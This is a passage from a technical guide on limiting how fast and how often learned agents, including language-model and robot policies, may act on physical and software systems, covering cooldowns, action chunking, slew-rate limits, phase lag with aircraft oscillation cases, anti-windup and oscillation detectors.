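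A token can stand for something other than a percentage point, such as one restart by a language-model agent that looks after servers. The bucket could hold three tokens and gain one every ten minutes. Commands that only read data could require no token. The agent could then inspect a fault any number of times but could not restart the same service over and over.

### Choosing the interval

The interval can't be shorter than the time the agent needs to produce an action, or requests pile up. *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving* (2026) divides this delay for a robot into three parts: sending the observation to the server, running the model, and returning the action to the robot.

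The agent should also observe the effect of one action before it takes the next. Suppose the valve's thermometer lags by 12 seconds and inference takes 3, so an action's effect can influence a new command only after 15 seconds. If the agent acts every 5 seconds and opens the valve by 5 points whenever the thermometer reads 0.5 °C too warm, it responds to the same error three times and opens the valve by 15 points instead of 5. A minimum interval of 15 seconds between actions prevents this. Giving the model its recent actions as input also prevents it, provided the model learned in training to allow for their delayed effects.

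Disturbances limit how long the interval between actions can be. If a disturbance arrives just after the measurement for one action, the agent can't respond until the action after that, so the longest wait is the interval plus the full delay. If both are 15 seconds, a jump in heat load that moves the balance point to 80% warms the room by 0.06 × 30 = 1.8 °C before the agent responds. That leaves 0.2 °C for the correction, which is too little if a step limit spreads the correction over several actions. When the shortest workable interval is longer than the longest safe one, the learned model is too slow to control the system by itself and needs a faster controller underneath it.

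### Cooldowns and stabilization windows

Cloud software has used cadence limits for years. Kubernetes is an open-source system that runs programs across many machines. Its autoscaler adjusts the number of copies of a program to match demand. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, the current documentation, describes a loop that runs every 15 seconds by default and computes

desired copies = current copies × measured load / target load, rounded up.

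The autoscaler does nothing if the measured load is within 10% of the target. It can add copies immediately, but it never goes below the highest number it computed in the last 300 seconds, a period called the *stabilization window*. Suppose it computes 20, 12, 18 and 11 copies in four successive minutes and 12 in every minute after that. It keeps 20 copies for five minutes, then 18 for two minutes, then 12. Without the window, it would have removed eight copies, added six and removed seven more within three minutes.

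The asymmetry exists because a spare copy wastes some money, while a missing one can make the service fail. An engineer could put the same window behind a learned autoscaler without changing the model. The window would not suit the cooling valve, where too warm and too cold are equally harmful, because always taking the larger opening would make the room too cold.

The window delays a reduction but doesn't limit its size. By default, after five minutes of low figures, the autoscaler may remove every copy above the configured minimum in one step. Separate scaling policies limit the rate over a stated period. The documentation's example lets the autoscaler remove 4 copies or 10% of them per minute, whichever is more. Going from 80 copies to 10 then takes 14 steps, which gives an operator time to notice a mistake. When scaling up, the default lets the number of copies double every 15 seconds,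 so a faulty load reading could turn 10 copies into 160 within a minute unless a maximum stops it. Kubernetes' *KEP-853*, the proposal behind these settings, includes a case where a service scales up as fast as possible and down very gradually, with a fast setting that lets it grow tenfold per minute.

Kubernetes also accounts for actions that have not yet taken effect. New copies often use a lot of processing power while starting, which could look like rising demand and trigger still more copies. The autoscaler ignores a new copy's processor readings for up to five minutes after it starts, unless the copy is ready and was ready throughout the measurement. Before adding copies, the autoscaler counts those still starting as carrying no load, which makes the increase smaller. If this correction would reverse the decision, the autoscaler leaves the number of copies unchanged.

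Power-grid simulators use *cooldowns*, which bar an agent from changing the same component again for a set number of steps. Grid2Op, a simulator for training and testing agents that run electricity networks, gives an example with a three-step cooldown in its *Rules of the Game*. After the agent disconnects a line, the simulator refuses the next three attempts to change that line and accepts the fourth. It replaces each refused action with doing nothing. The cooldown applies to each component separately, so the agent can still change other lines and substations.

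One action can start a cooldown on more than one component. In another example, the agent rearranges a substation and disconnects a line in the same action. When it then tries to rearrange the substation at the line's other end, the simulator rejects the whole action because it would reconnect the line during its cooldown. The action would be legal if it left the line out. Grid2Op includes the remaining cooldowns in the agent's observations, and any limiter that rejects actions should do the same. Otherwise the agent may keep submitting a rejected action, which does nothing to help the network.

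According to Grid2Op's *Parameters*, cooldowns are off by default, and a line that stays above its thermal limit disconnects after two steps. With a three-step cooldown, an agent that rearranges a substation just before a nearby line overloads can't rearrange it again until the line has disconnected. The agent may be able to act elsewhere, but by default it can change only one substation and one line per step.

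### Blocks of robot actions

Many robot policies produce a block of actions, called an *action chunk*, each time they run, because their models are too slow to run before every movement. The largest of these models are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) distinguishes the number of actions predicted from the number carried out before the robot switches to a new block. Carrying out more actions per block makes the robot slower to react to changes, but carrying out fewer makes it switch more often between blocks that may disagree. For example, one block may take the arm over an obstacle and the next one under it, so switching between them jerks the arm.

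Robots can also pause between blocks of actions. In synchronous execution, the robot finishes one block before the model computes the next. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) notes that the robot either stands idle or repeats its last action at every boundary between blocks. In asynchronous execution, the model computes the next block while the robot is still moving.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, derive how long a robot takes to react to a sudden event. Write L for the inference time and E for the time spent carrying out each block. An event just before an inference gets a response after L. An event just after an inference has begun must wait for the next one. Since events come at random moments, the reaction time is spread evenly over these ranges:

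| Execution | Shortest | Longest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | L | 2L + E | 1.5L + 0.5E |
| Asynchronous | L | L + E | L + 0.5E |

On a consumer graphics card, the model π0.5 took 303 ms per inference while the robot acted 30 times a second. Asynchronous execution without pauses requires E to be at least L, which here means at least 10 actions, or 333 ms. The average reaction time is then 470 ms, against 622 ms for synchronous execution with the same block. A safety calculation should use the longest reaction times, which are 637 ms and 940 ms respectively. Running asynchronously saves only half an inference time on average, so Lu and colleagues also changed how the model generates a block so that the first action is ready early, which reduced the average to 372 ms. In a table-tennis test, the synchronous robot did not respond to incoming balls.

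With asynchronous execution, by the time a new block is ready, the robot has moved from the position the model used to compute it. Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured the effect on simulated manipulation tasks. When the robot simply switched to the newest block, success fell from about 61% without delay to 10–12% with a delay of 20 steps. At 50 actions per second, Agouzoul estimates a delay of 2 steps for a processor on the robot and 13 for a slow cloud server reached over 4G.

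Black and colleagues reduce the jerk by making each new block continue the old one. They fix the actions that the robot will certainly carry out during inference and have the model fill in the rest, as image software fills in a missing part of a picture. Their robot lit a match with delays of over 300 ms and made the same movements 20% faster than with synchronous execution. In Agouzoul's comparison, this method did best at short delays, but its score fell from about 75% to 20% when the delay reached 20 steps. A small extra network that corrected every action using the latest observation still scored about 58%.

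Shorter blocks can even make a robot stall. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) had a robot pick cubes from a conveyor belt with two versions of the same policy. The first worked best when it carried out 5 actions per block, and the second when it carried out 15. The second version barely moved during the first few actions of each block. When it replanned sooner, the scene had barely changed, so it predicted the same slow start again and the robot stalled. Every command arrived on time, so a watchdog that checked only for fresh commands would not have detected the stall.

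With 10 actions per block, the synchronous policies succeeded in 20% of trials and the asynchronous ones in 60–75%. The method that joined blocks most smoothly did best, and lower latency alone did not help. Each setting had only 15 to 20 trials on the real robot, which is enough to support the large gap between synchronous and asynchronous execution but too few to rank methods with similar success rates.

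Speeding up or slowing down a trained policy can lower its success rate. In simulation, Hu and colleagues doubled the requested speed of a policy that normally succeeded 89% of the time. Success fell to 61% when they merged skipped movements into larger ones, and to 46% when they skipped actions and doubled the size of the rest. Their adaptive method kept success at 89%. Engineers who change the interval between a trained agent's actions should therefore test the agent again at the new interval.

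The robot can vary the interval between inferences. In *React When You Need To*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) let it carry out as much of each 50-action block as it can without pausing, but start a new inference early if the scene changes. Up to 15 times a second, a small network measures how much the current camera image differs from the one used to generate the latest block. It triggers an inference when two consecutive readings exceed the 90th percentile of readings from undisturbed demonstrations. Across three real-world settings, which included a person repeatedly moving the target or blocking the arm, the robot succeeded 95% of the time on average, 55 percentage points more than the best competing method.

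Li and colleagues found no benefit from a different adaptive rule, which replanned when the model was uncertain about its actions. Uncertainty is a poor signal for when to replan. A model may be uncertain because two grasps are equally good, in which case a new image doesn't help, and it may be confident about grasping a cube that is about to move away. The rule also added inference time. A trigger for early replanning should depend on evidence that the world has changed, and should be quick to compute.

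*Physical AI* points out that safety monitoring can continue while a block of actions runs, but new observations don't change the planned actions unless something interrupts them. The limiter must therefore check every action in a block and the jump from the end of one block to the start of the next. After a trip, the switch must discard the actions still waiting, or the robot may carry them out when the agent regains control.

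### A slow model above a fast controller

If a model can't act often enough, it can adjust a conventional controller that does. For the valve, this could be a rule that measures the temperature continuously and, from a baseline of 50%, opens the valve by 10 percentage points for each degree above target. By itself, this rule leaves a steady-state error when the heat load changes. If the new load requires the valve to be 80% open, the room settles 3 °C too warm. A learned model could predict the load and reset the baseline every few minutes.

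The fast rule also limits the harm from a wrong prediction. If the baseline is 5 points off, the temperature settles 0.5 °C from its target. When the agent set the valve directly, the same error shifted the temperature by 2 °C in 200 seconds, and the temperature kept drifting.

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, give a general form of this argument. They write the model's output as the ideal setting plus an error, and assume that the chance of an error larger than any given size has a known bound. If the fast controller responds to its settings in proportion or less, then

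change in the command ≤ L × error in the setting,

where L is a fixed number. The error therefore acts like an outside disturbance of limited size. The fast loop must also be *input-to-state stable*, meaning that disturbances of limited size cause deviations of limited size. Under these conditions, the system stays within some distance of its target, and that distance grows with the size of the model's error and with the time between calls.

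The valve example shows why the time between calls matters. Suppose the model's baseline is up to 5 points wrong when it is computed, and the heat load then moves the balance point by up to 1 point per minute. After T minutes the baseline may be 5 + T points wrong, so the temperature may be (5 + T)/10 °C from its target. With a new baseline every 5 minutes, the temperature may be off by up to 1 °C. With one every 15 minutes, it may be off by up to 2 °C, which is the most allowed. T is the time from the measurement used for one baseline until the next baseline takes effect, so it includes the inference time.

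Du and Chan call their condition "a design template, not a theorem", because designers have to show that its assumptions hold for each system. The bound on the model's error is the hardest to justify, since a language model may occasionally produce a wildly wrong setting. Clamping the setting to a fixed range gives a firm bound whatever the model does. Du and Chan found almost no formal stability proofs for systems with a language model in the loop, and regard this as the field's central open problem. They conclude that guarantees weaken as the model gets closer to the fast loop, and are weakest where it issues the commands itself.

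In *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels*, Wadayama (2026) built and simulated a system in which a language model adjusts the settings of a conventional optimiser. The optimiser divides transmission power among eight radio channels, updating on a timescale of milliseconds. The language model, normally called every 1 to 3 seconds, reads the state of the channels and a written policy, such as "Maximize total throughput". It can change only the priority weight of each channel and the total power budget. The software allows only one call at a time, so it skips the next call if the last one hasn't returned.

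Several checks stand between the model and the optimiser. The software sets negative weights to zero, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and uses equal weights if all of them are zero. It clamps the power budget to a safe range. It then smooths each change:

new setting = (1 − β) × old setting + β × proposed setting.

The experiments use β = 0.5, so one bad proposal moves the setting only halfway to the proposed value. If a call fails or returns unreadable output, the last valid setting stays in effect. The optimiser keeps total power within the budget at every step, whatever weights the model proposes.

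In one test, the policy was to give all channels equal information rates. After 150 of 300 steps, Wadayama reversed the channel strengths, making the strongest channel the weakest. The model was called every 20 steps without notice of the change and responded at step 160. At the end, the gap between the best and worst channels was 0.22 bits, against 0.55 bits for the optimiser with fixed equal weights. The optimiser adapted to the new strengths within 20 to 40 steps without help, but only the model's weights brought the channels closer together. The comparison covers a single simulated scenario, and equal weights were never meant to equalise the rates.

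Smoothing delays correct changes, and retention can keep a setting in force after it has become harmful. With β = 0.5, a correct new proposal takes four calls to reach 94% of its effect, which in this test means about 70 steps after the reversal. If the model had failed just before the reversal, the old weights would have kept favouring a channel that was now the strongest, which is worse for this policy than equal weights. A retained setting therefore needs a maximum age, after which the system returns to a neutral setting.

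### When acting slowly is the danger

Like step limits, cadence limits delay good actions along with bad ones. The table compares the temperature changes caused by bad actions and by delayed good ones for the valve, with a 5-point step limit and no measurement delay. The middle column gives the temperature shift if the agent steps the wrong way for a minute before the watchdog trips. The right-hand column gives the temperature rise if the agent works perfectly but the heat load jumps just after an action, moving the balance point to 80%.

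| Interval | One minute of wrong steps | Sudden heat load |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 3.75 °C | 1.05 °C |
| 10 s | 2.1 °C | 2.1 °C |
| 15 s | 1.5 °C | 3.15 °C |
| 20 s | 1.2 °C | 4.2 °C |

None of these intervals keeps both figures within 2 °C when the watchdog trips after 60 seconds. If it trips after 40 seconds instead, an agent that acts every 5 seconds can cause a harmful temperature change of at most 1.8 °C, and it still limits the rise from the heat load to 1.05 °C.

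Where detection can't be that fast, the limits can differ by situation. If one direction is clearly safer, such as adding servers rather than removing them, the agent can move quickly in that direction and slowly in the other. A token bucket allows a rapid response after a quiet period, but an agent that constantly makes small, unnecessary changes will have no tokens left in an emergency. A separate sensor can permit an early action, but the agent's own mistakes should not be able to trigger it, or one bad action will allow another. The rule for exempting the fallback from step limits also applies to minimum intervals and cooldowns. If the fallback has to obey a cooldown, for example because a compressor needs to rest between starts, the designer must count that wait as part of the emergency response time.

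## Checking that the limits do not cause oscillation

Step limits and slew-rate limits delay large corrections, which can make an otherwise stable loop oscillate. For a simple loop, a designer can calculate when this will happen.

### Phase lag and phase margin

*Phase lag* is a delay expressed as a fraction of a cycle, where a full cycle is 360 degrees. If a signal repeats every 120 seconds and runs 20 seconds late, its phase lag is 60 degrees. The same delay would be a phase lag of 120 degrees for a signal that repeats every 60 seconds.

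A correction that lags by 180 degrees arrives half a cycle late and adds to the deviation it should remove. If it is also large enough to replace the amplitude lost in each cycle, the oscillation continues. The *phase margin* is the extra lag a loop can tolerate before it reaches that point.

The temperature lags the cooling valve by 90 degrees of phase. It falls while the valve is more than 50% open, so it reaches its lowest point when the valve closes back through 50%, a quarter of a cycle after the valve was furthest open. The loop can oscillate if its total lag reaches 180 degrees, which leaves 90 degrees for the rest of the loop.

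### How much lag a slew limit adds

Suppose the agent's requests swing around 50% as a sine wave, A sin(ωt), where A is the amplitude in percentage points and ω, the angular frequency, is 2π divided by the period in seconds. The request changes fastest as it passes through 50%, at Aω percentage points per second. If the slew limit R is at least Aω, the limiter leaves the requests unchanged.

If Aω is well above R, the valve never catches up. It moves at R in one direction until it meets the request coming back, then turns and moves at R in the other direction, which makes its path a triangular wave. Klyde and Mitchell (2003), in *Investigating the Role of Rate Limiting in Pilot-Induced Oscillations*, derive its size and lag for aircraft control surfaces:

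1. The valve takes half a period, π/ω seconds, to move from one extreme to the other. It covers πR/ω points in that time, so its amplitude is πR/(2ω).
2. The valve turns when the falling request equals the valve's position. If this happens at an angle φ after the request's peak, the request at that moment is A cos φ.
3. Setting the two equal gives A cos φ = πR/(2ω), so

lag = arccos(πR / (2Aω)).

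This is the *describing function* method, which replaces a nonlinear part with its response to a sine wave. The formula holds when Aω is at least 1.86R, and at 1.86R the lag is already 32 degrees. When Aω is between R and 1.86R, the valve follows the request for part of each cycle and the lag is smaller.

A value limit alone does not add this kind of lag. It cuts off the peaks of the wave, but the valve still reverses in step with the request.

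Suppose the valve's rate limit R is 0.5 points per second and the request varies sinusoidally with an amplitude of 30 points and a period of 120 seconds. The request then changes at up to 1.57 points per second, about three times the limit. The valve swings by only ±15 points and lags the request by arccos(15/30) = 60 degrees, or 20 seconds.

The agent also sends a new request only every 10 seconds. The request stays constant in between, so it is 5 seconds out of date on average, which adds another 15 degrees of lag. That leaves 15 degrees of the 90-degree margin, which is equivalent to 5 seconds of further delay. The table shows how the lag depends on the size of the swing at this period.

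| Requested swing | Actual swing | Lag from the limiter | Lag from holding | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | ±5 | 0° | 15° | 75° |
| ±9 points | ±9 | 0° | 15° | 75° |
| ±18 points | ±15 | 34° | 15° | 41° |
| ±30 points | ±15 | 60° | 15° | 15° |
| ±50 points | ±15 | 73° | 15° | 2° |

The limiter has no effect on swings of up to ±9 points, but doubling the swing to ±18 points adds 34 degrees of phase lag. A test with only small movements would therefore not reveal this lag.

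Smoothing filters also reduce the stability margin. According to *ZAPS-DA* (2026), a filter that averages over w steps delays commands by (w − 1)/2 steps, or 0.8 seconds for a 17-step filter at ten actions per second. *ZAPS-DA* instead trains a second network to produce the smoothed actions directly. In 150 simulated driving episodes, the median lag of that network's steering was zero.

### A loop that is stable only for small errors

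The limiter also makes the valve's movements smaller, which counteracts oscillation. In the ±30-point case, the temperature swings by only ±0.45 °C, so the agent would have to request about 67 points per degree to sustain the oscillation. The agent and the other delays determine whether the lag or the reduction in movement has the larger effect.

Suppose an agent opens the valve 35 points for each degree above target. We treat the loop's total delay as a constant 20 seconds, made up of the earlier 12 seconds for the thermometer and 3 for inference, plus 5 for holding. Without a limiter, this loop is stable and each swing is smaller than the last, but its phase margin is only 10 degrees.

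With the limit of 0.5 points per second added, the agent takes over with the valve at 50% and the room 1 °C too warm. The temperature overshoots to 1.13 °C too cold, then swings to 1.29 °C too warm, 1.49 too cold, 1.74 too warm and 2.04 too cold. It passes the allowed departure of 2 °C in less than nine minutes, although nothing has failed and the agent is doing exactly what it did before. The swings die away if the room starts only 0.5 °C too warm, and the boundary between the two outcomes is at about 0.6 °C.

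### Evidence from aircraft

A *pilot-induced oscillation* is an unwanted oscillation caused by the pilot's own efforts to control the aircraft. The pilot acts as a feedback controller with a delay, as a learned agent does. According to the National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997), control surfaces were moving at their rate limit in most of the severe cases with flight recordings. That alone doesn't show that the limits caused the oscillations, because any large oscillation will drive the surfaces to their rate limit.

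Some of the clearest evidence comes from the X-15 research aircraft, which began to pitch up and down while landing from its first flight, in June 1959. The oscillation had a frequency of about 3.3 radians per second, and the horizontal stabiliser could move at no more than 15 degrees per second. Klyde and Mitchell found that the standard linear criteria, which ignore rate limits, did not predict such oscillations. At the observed frequency, a commanded swing of ±3 degrees stays within the limit. Larger swings exceed it, and the formula gives a lag of 37 degrees at ±9 degrees and 62 degrees at ±15.

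*Phase compensation design for prevention of PIO due to actuator rate saturation* (Alcalá, Gordillo and Aracil, 2004) tested the describing function method on a model of this aircraft. The method predicted that oscillation would become possible at a pilot gain (how strongly the pilot responds to an error) of 2.52. In simulation, oscillation appeared from 2.6.

The YF-22, a prototype fighter, crashed onto a runway in April 1992 after four or five pitch oscillations that began about 40 feet above the ground. When the pilot raised the landing gear, the aircraft's response to the stick automatically changed in strength. The National Research Council's *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (1997) identifies this change as the trigger. The tail then moved at its rate limit of 60 degrees per second almost throughout the oscillations. At the recorded frequency of 4.2 radians per second,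 the formula gives a swing of ±22 degrees, close to the ±20 degrees recorded. The limit was clearly active, but it did not start the oscillations, and the book says only that the accident "appears to involve" it.

In August 1993 a Swedish JAS 39 Gripen fighter crashed during a display over Stockholm. SHK's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by Sweden's accident investigation board, found that a large stick movement drove the control surfaces to their maximum rate, which increased the delay between stick and response and led to an oscillation in roll and pitch. The aircraft was out of control about 2.5 seconds after the pilot began to leave a turn. According to an analysis quoted by the National Research Council, the delay rose from under 100 milliseconds to around 800.

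SHK attributes the 1993 Gripen crash to an imbalance in the control system, which let the pilot command more than the control surfaces could deliver in time. It also blames control-system deficiencies for a Gripen crash in 1989, but does not single out rate limits. Klyde and Mitchell list both crashes as involving rate limiting. In *Flight Control System Design with Rate Saturating Actuators* (1997), Hess and Snell wrote only that rate limiting was "possibly" implicated in the 1993 crash, but SHK's finding is stronger evidence.

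*Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* (Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen, 1997), written by engineers at the manufacturer, Saab, states that such an aircraft's control system typically has a 45-degree phase margin. By the formula, a limiter uses up this entire margin when the command changes at 2.2 times the permitted rate.

A 1997 flight experiment shows the effect of rate limits more clearly than any accident can. Klyde and Mitchell describe how three pilots flew an aircraft that could imitate others, with seven rate limits from 10 to 157 degrees per second. One imitated aircraft was stable by itself and responded quickly. No pilot reported an oscillation in it, even at the lowest limit, and a limit of 30 degrees per second slightly improved its ratings by softening its abrupt response. Another handled the same way in normal flight, but only because automatic feedback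 stabilised an unstable airframe. Each reduction of its rate limit led to at least one growing oscillation.

The unstable aircraft also shows that a limit chosen from logs of normal operation can be too low. With no added limit, its elevator moved at less than 20 degrees per second for over 90% of the recorded run. But when a limit of 20 degrees per second was added, the elevator was rate-limited for most of the run, and the oscillation grew until the safety pilot took over.

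The effect can also occur without a human in the loop. *Stabilization of a Pitch Axis Flight Control Experiment with Input Rate Saturation* (Murray, 1999) reports a laboratory experiment in which rate limits made an automatic linear controller unstable. A controller designed for the limits kept the same apparatus stable with little loss of performance.

### Limiters that reverse immediately

An ordinary limiter lags because, after the request has turned round, the valve keeps moving towards it until the two meet. A *phase-compensated rate limiter* reverses the output almost as soon as the request reverses. Klyde and Mitchell describe three versions:

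- The US Navy's uses logic. It reverses the actuator when the actuator is at its rate limit and moving in the opposite direction to its command.
- Saab's, developed for the Gripen, feeds a filtered signal back around the limiter, and a bypass passes on the fast part of the command.
- The third, which Hanke (1998) presents in *Phase compensation*, shrinks the command in advance by the amount the limiter would have shrunk it, so the output can follow without extra lag.

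The drawback is that the actuator may no longer move to the commanded position. Hess and Snell analyse a simple version that limits each change in the command and adds up the limited changes. In their example, it added 0.12 seconds of delay, compared with 0.55 seconds for an ordinary limit. But its output doesn't return to the commanded value by itself.

This could be dangerous on the valve. Suppose the agent requests a jump from 50% to 80%, and the limiter passes on only 5 of the 30 points, so the valve moves to 55%. The agent then returns to 50% in six steps of 5 points, all of which the limiter allows. The valve ends at 25% while the agent is requesting 50%, and the temperature drifts by 2 °C in 40 seconds. Hess and Snell compensate with extra integral action, which keeps correcting until the error is gone. This slightly reduces the stability margin in normal operation.

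Other designs keep the offset smaller. *Phase Compensated Rate Limiters for Alleviation of Pilot-Induced Oscillations* (Kendall, 2005) reports that they can recover much of the lost phase with minimal temporary offset after rapid reversals. The Navy's filter was sensitive to noise and tended to build up an offset, and Saab's adds some delay. Alcalá and colleagues note that stronger compensation makes the loop more robust but worsens its response.

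In *Flight Testing of a Rate Saturation Compensation Scheme on the ATTAS Aircraft*, Brieger, Kerr and colleagues (2006) object that such filters ignore the aircraft's dynamics, do not guarantee stability and need ad hoc tuning. They instead designed a compensator from a model of the aircraft, and two pilots flew with it in July 2006. It improved some oscillation ratings by two points on a six-point scale. But both pilots found the aircraft sluggish at times, and one still experienced two oscillations on final approach with a compensator active.

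For a learned controller, an ordinary limiter with enough margin is usually the better choice. Its output always moves toward the latest request, which makes faults easier to trace.

### When the controller does not know its command was cut

A limiter can also cause oscillation through the controller's memory. Many conventional controllers contain an *integrator*, which adds up the error over time to remove steady-state errors. If the actuator is at its limit, the error persists and the integrator keeps adding it up, even though the integrator's growing output has no further effect, a problem called *integrator windup*. When conditions change, the integrator must first cancel the error it has accumulated.

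Suppose a conventional rule opens the valve 10 points per degree above target, and an integrator adds 0.1 points per second per degree. A value limit stops the valve at 70%. A new heat load needs exactly 70% to hold the temperature steady, so the room stays 1 °C too warm, and over five minutes the rule's requested opening climbs from 70% to 100%. Then the load returns to normal. The valve stays at 70% for another 69 seconds while the request comes down, and the room cools to 2.6 °C below target. If the integrator had stopped at the limit, the room would have cooled to only 0.7 °C below target.

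The classic remedy for windup is *back-calculation*. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) explains that the controller subtracts the applied command from the requested one and feeds the scaled difference back to the integrator. *Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation* (2026) notes that windup can occur under a rate limit even without an integrator, and its method feeds the same difference back to the controller's output.

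A neural network can wind up during training. Many reinforcement-learning methods sample actions at random around an average that the network sets. *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021) describes how that average can drift so far past a limit that hardly any sampled actions fall within it, so the agent effectively stops exploring.

The agent should receive the last *applied* action as an input, not just its last request. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Action* (2025), an agent learned to suppress the vibration of a cylinder in flowing water using a motor that responded late. When its inputs included its two previous motor commands, it reduced the vibration by more than 95%. Without them, it acted too slowly and did worse. The motor received those commands, so in a system with a limiter, the equivalent input is the limiter's output. A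 language-model agent needs the same information in words. If it asks for 50 restarts and the limiter allows 10, the harness should report that 10 were allowed.

As the DD-SRad experiments suggested, the limiter should also be present during training, and the learning algorithm should account for it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent trained behind a filter may come to rely on it, so loosening or removing a limit later requires a new test.

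*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) tested, on a small drone, a filter that corrects unsafe commands. Agents trained with the filter earned average returns of 306 to 316, against 264 and 312 for two versions trained without it, so the filter made little difference to the return compared with the better of those two. Penalizing corrections more heavily made the flying smoother, cutting the rate of change of the commands by about a third.

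### A checking procedure

A neural network has no single gain, because it may respond quite differently to large and small errors. The formula can help narrow down where to look for oscillation, but checking for it requires running the actual agent.

1. **Measure how much delay the loop tolerates.** In a simulator with the limiter off, add an artificial delay between agent and actuator, and increase it until a disturbance no longer dies away. Repeat this for small and large disturbances. The 35-point agent tolerates only 2.4 seconds beyond its existing 20.
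2. **Sweep the limiter alone.** Feed it sine waves over a grid of amplitudes and periods, and record the lag in seconds. For the valve, the amplitudes should run from ±2 to ±50 points and the periods from 40 seconds to 10 minutes. A lag well above the formula's value points to a second limiter or a filter that somebody forgot.
3. **Mark the risky combinations,** where the lag from step 2 exceeds the tolerance from step 1. These are warnings, not failures, because the limiter also reduces the movement.
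4. **Close the loop with the limiter on.** Vary the heat load at each marked period, raise the amplitude in steps, lower it again, and then stop the disturbance. Also apply sudden large disturbances from a quiet start. Each swing after the disturbance ends should be smaller than the last, and the temperature should stay within its allowed departure.
5. **Repeat under the worst conditions:** the slowest inference, the oldest measurements and the tightest limits. Repeat it for every new version of the agent too.

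Step 4 includes sudden disturbances because a gradual build-up can miss the problem. The National Research Council describes a test of an F-14 fighter whose backup control system had cut the tail's maximum rate from 35 to 10 degrees per second. The team brought it towards a tanker in stages, and it handled well to within about 5 feet of the refuelling basket. On contact, it pitched violently out of control. Data from a later test with a similar result showed that the pilot's inputs had tripled in the last seconds, as the task changed from holding formation to hitting the basket.

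The amplitudes in step 2 should cover everything the agent can output, not only what it normally outputs. The Gripen's developers knew before the 1993 crash that the aircraft could go out of control in this way, but judged that no pilot would steer in a way that caused it.

If one agent does not oscillate under the limits, that is only weak evidence that another won't. In a ground simulator, six of seven pilots lost control of the unstable aircraft from the 1997 experiment, while the seventh flew it twice without trouble because of gentler corrections. Simulators can also miss the problem. Investigators could not reproduce the YF-22 oscillation in piloted simulations, and SHK found that Gripen pilots moved the stick less in the simulator than in similar flights. The last round of tests should therefore be run on the real system, starting with small disturbances, with a fallback ready and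 an oscillation detector running.

If the loop fails this check, loosening the slew limit can help, but it also lets the agent's mistakes take effect faster. Shortening the delays avoids that drawback. Another option is to put a tighter value limit ahead of the slew limit, which reduces the request amplitude A and therefore the lag, since the lag depends on Aω/R. If requests are held between 41% and 59%, the valve's limiter adds no lag at periods of 120 seconds or more, but the agent can then handle only small changes in heat load.

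## Detecting oscillation

A loop that passes this procedure can still start to oscillate later, when a valve begins to stick, a thermometer starts responding more slowly, or the agent encounters conditions that the tests didn't cover. A detector that runs during operation has to detect the swings in time and distinguish them from ordinary corrections.

### What to measure

Oscillation can appear in the actions the agent proposes, in the actions the limiter passes on, and in the controlled quantity. Recording all three helps because each combination points to a different cause.

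| Proposed action | Applied action | Temperature | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swings | Steady | Steady | The agent is oscillating, but a limit hides it |
| Swings | Swings | Steady | The swings are too fast or too small to affect the room, but they wear the valve |
| Swings | Swings | Swings | The loop is oscillating, or the agent is responding to a periodic disturbance |
| Steady | Steady | Swings | The cause lies outside the agent |

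A value limit of 70% turns requests that swing between 80% and 100% into a constant 70%. The valve's position doesn't show the oscillation until the requests drop below the limit.

Valve swings that barely affect the temperature are also easy to overlook. If an agent alternates the valve between 45% and 55% at every action, the temperature moves by only 0.1 °C, but the valve reverses 8,640 times a day. Li and van Kampen note that neural-network controllers may switch rapidly like this when the error is close to zero. An alarm on the error would not detect this switching. Monitoring the valve also gives an earlier warning of larger swings, because the valve reverses a quarter of a cycle before the temperature does.

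### Counting reversals

The simplest detector counts how often the applied command changes direction:

1. Track the most extreme position since the last reversal.
2. When the command has moved back from that extreme by at least d points, count a reversal and start tracking the opposite extreme.
3. Discard reversals older than W seconds.
4. Trip when the count reaches n.

The minimum size d keeps the detector from counting noise as reversals. The count n allows for normal corrections, which often overshoot and come back, producing one or two reversals. For a language-model agent that keeps making and undoing the same edit, the equivalent of a reversal is a repeated state-action pair.

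Suppose d = 5 points, n = 4 and W = 6 minutes, and the valve starts to swing by ±15 points in a triangular wave with a period of 120 seconds. It reverses every 60 seconds, so the fourth reversal comes at most 240 seconds after the swinging begins. The valve moves at 0.5 points per second, so it needs another 10 seconds to move back 5 points and confirm that reversal. Detection therefore takes at most 250 seconds, or about four minutes.

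These settings miss swings smaller than 5 points from peak to peak. They also miss swings with a period longer than four minutes, or two thirds of W, because four reversals span one and a half cycles and must fit in the window. False trips occur when the heat load jumps back and forth every minute or two and the agent correctly follows it.

### How long the detector can wait

The detector can take four minutes to identify an oscillation because each half-cycle undoes the temperature change from the one before. Four minutes would be far too long for a run of wrong steps in one direction, which can use up the allowed departure in one minute. In each cycle, the valve spends 60 seconds above 50% and is on average 7.5 percentage points too far open during that time, which cools the room by 7.5 × 0.002 × 60 = 0.9 °C. The next half-cycle warms the room by the same amount, so the temperature swings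 by 0.9 °C from peak to peak, however many cycles the detector waits. If the room starts 1 °C too cold, it gets no colder than 1.9 °C below target.

The detector must trip before a growing oscillation becomes too large. With the agent that opens the valve 35 points per degree, and a slew limit of 0.5 points per second, the oscillation took just under nine minutes to pass 2 °C. The valve reverses about 46, 141, 242 and 352 seconds after the start, so the detector trips after about six minutes, almost three minutes before the oscillation passes 2 °C. With a four-minute window it would never have tripped, because these reversals are too far apart for four to fit. The designer should base the window length on the slowest dangerous oscillation found in the loop checks, and add a separate rule that trips at once if the swings are both large and growing.

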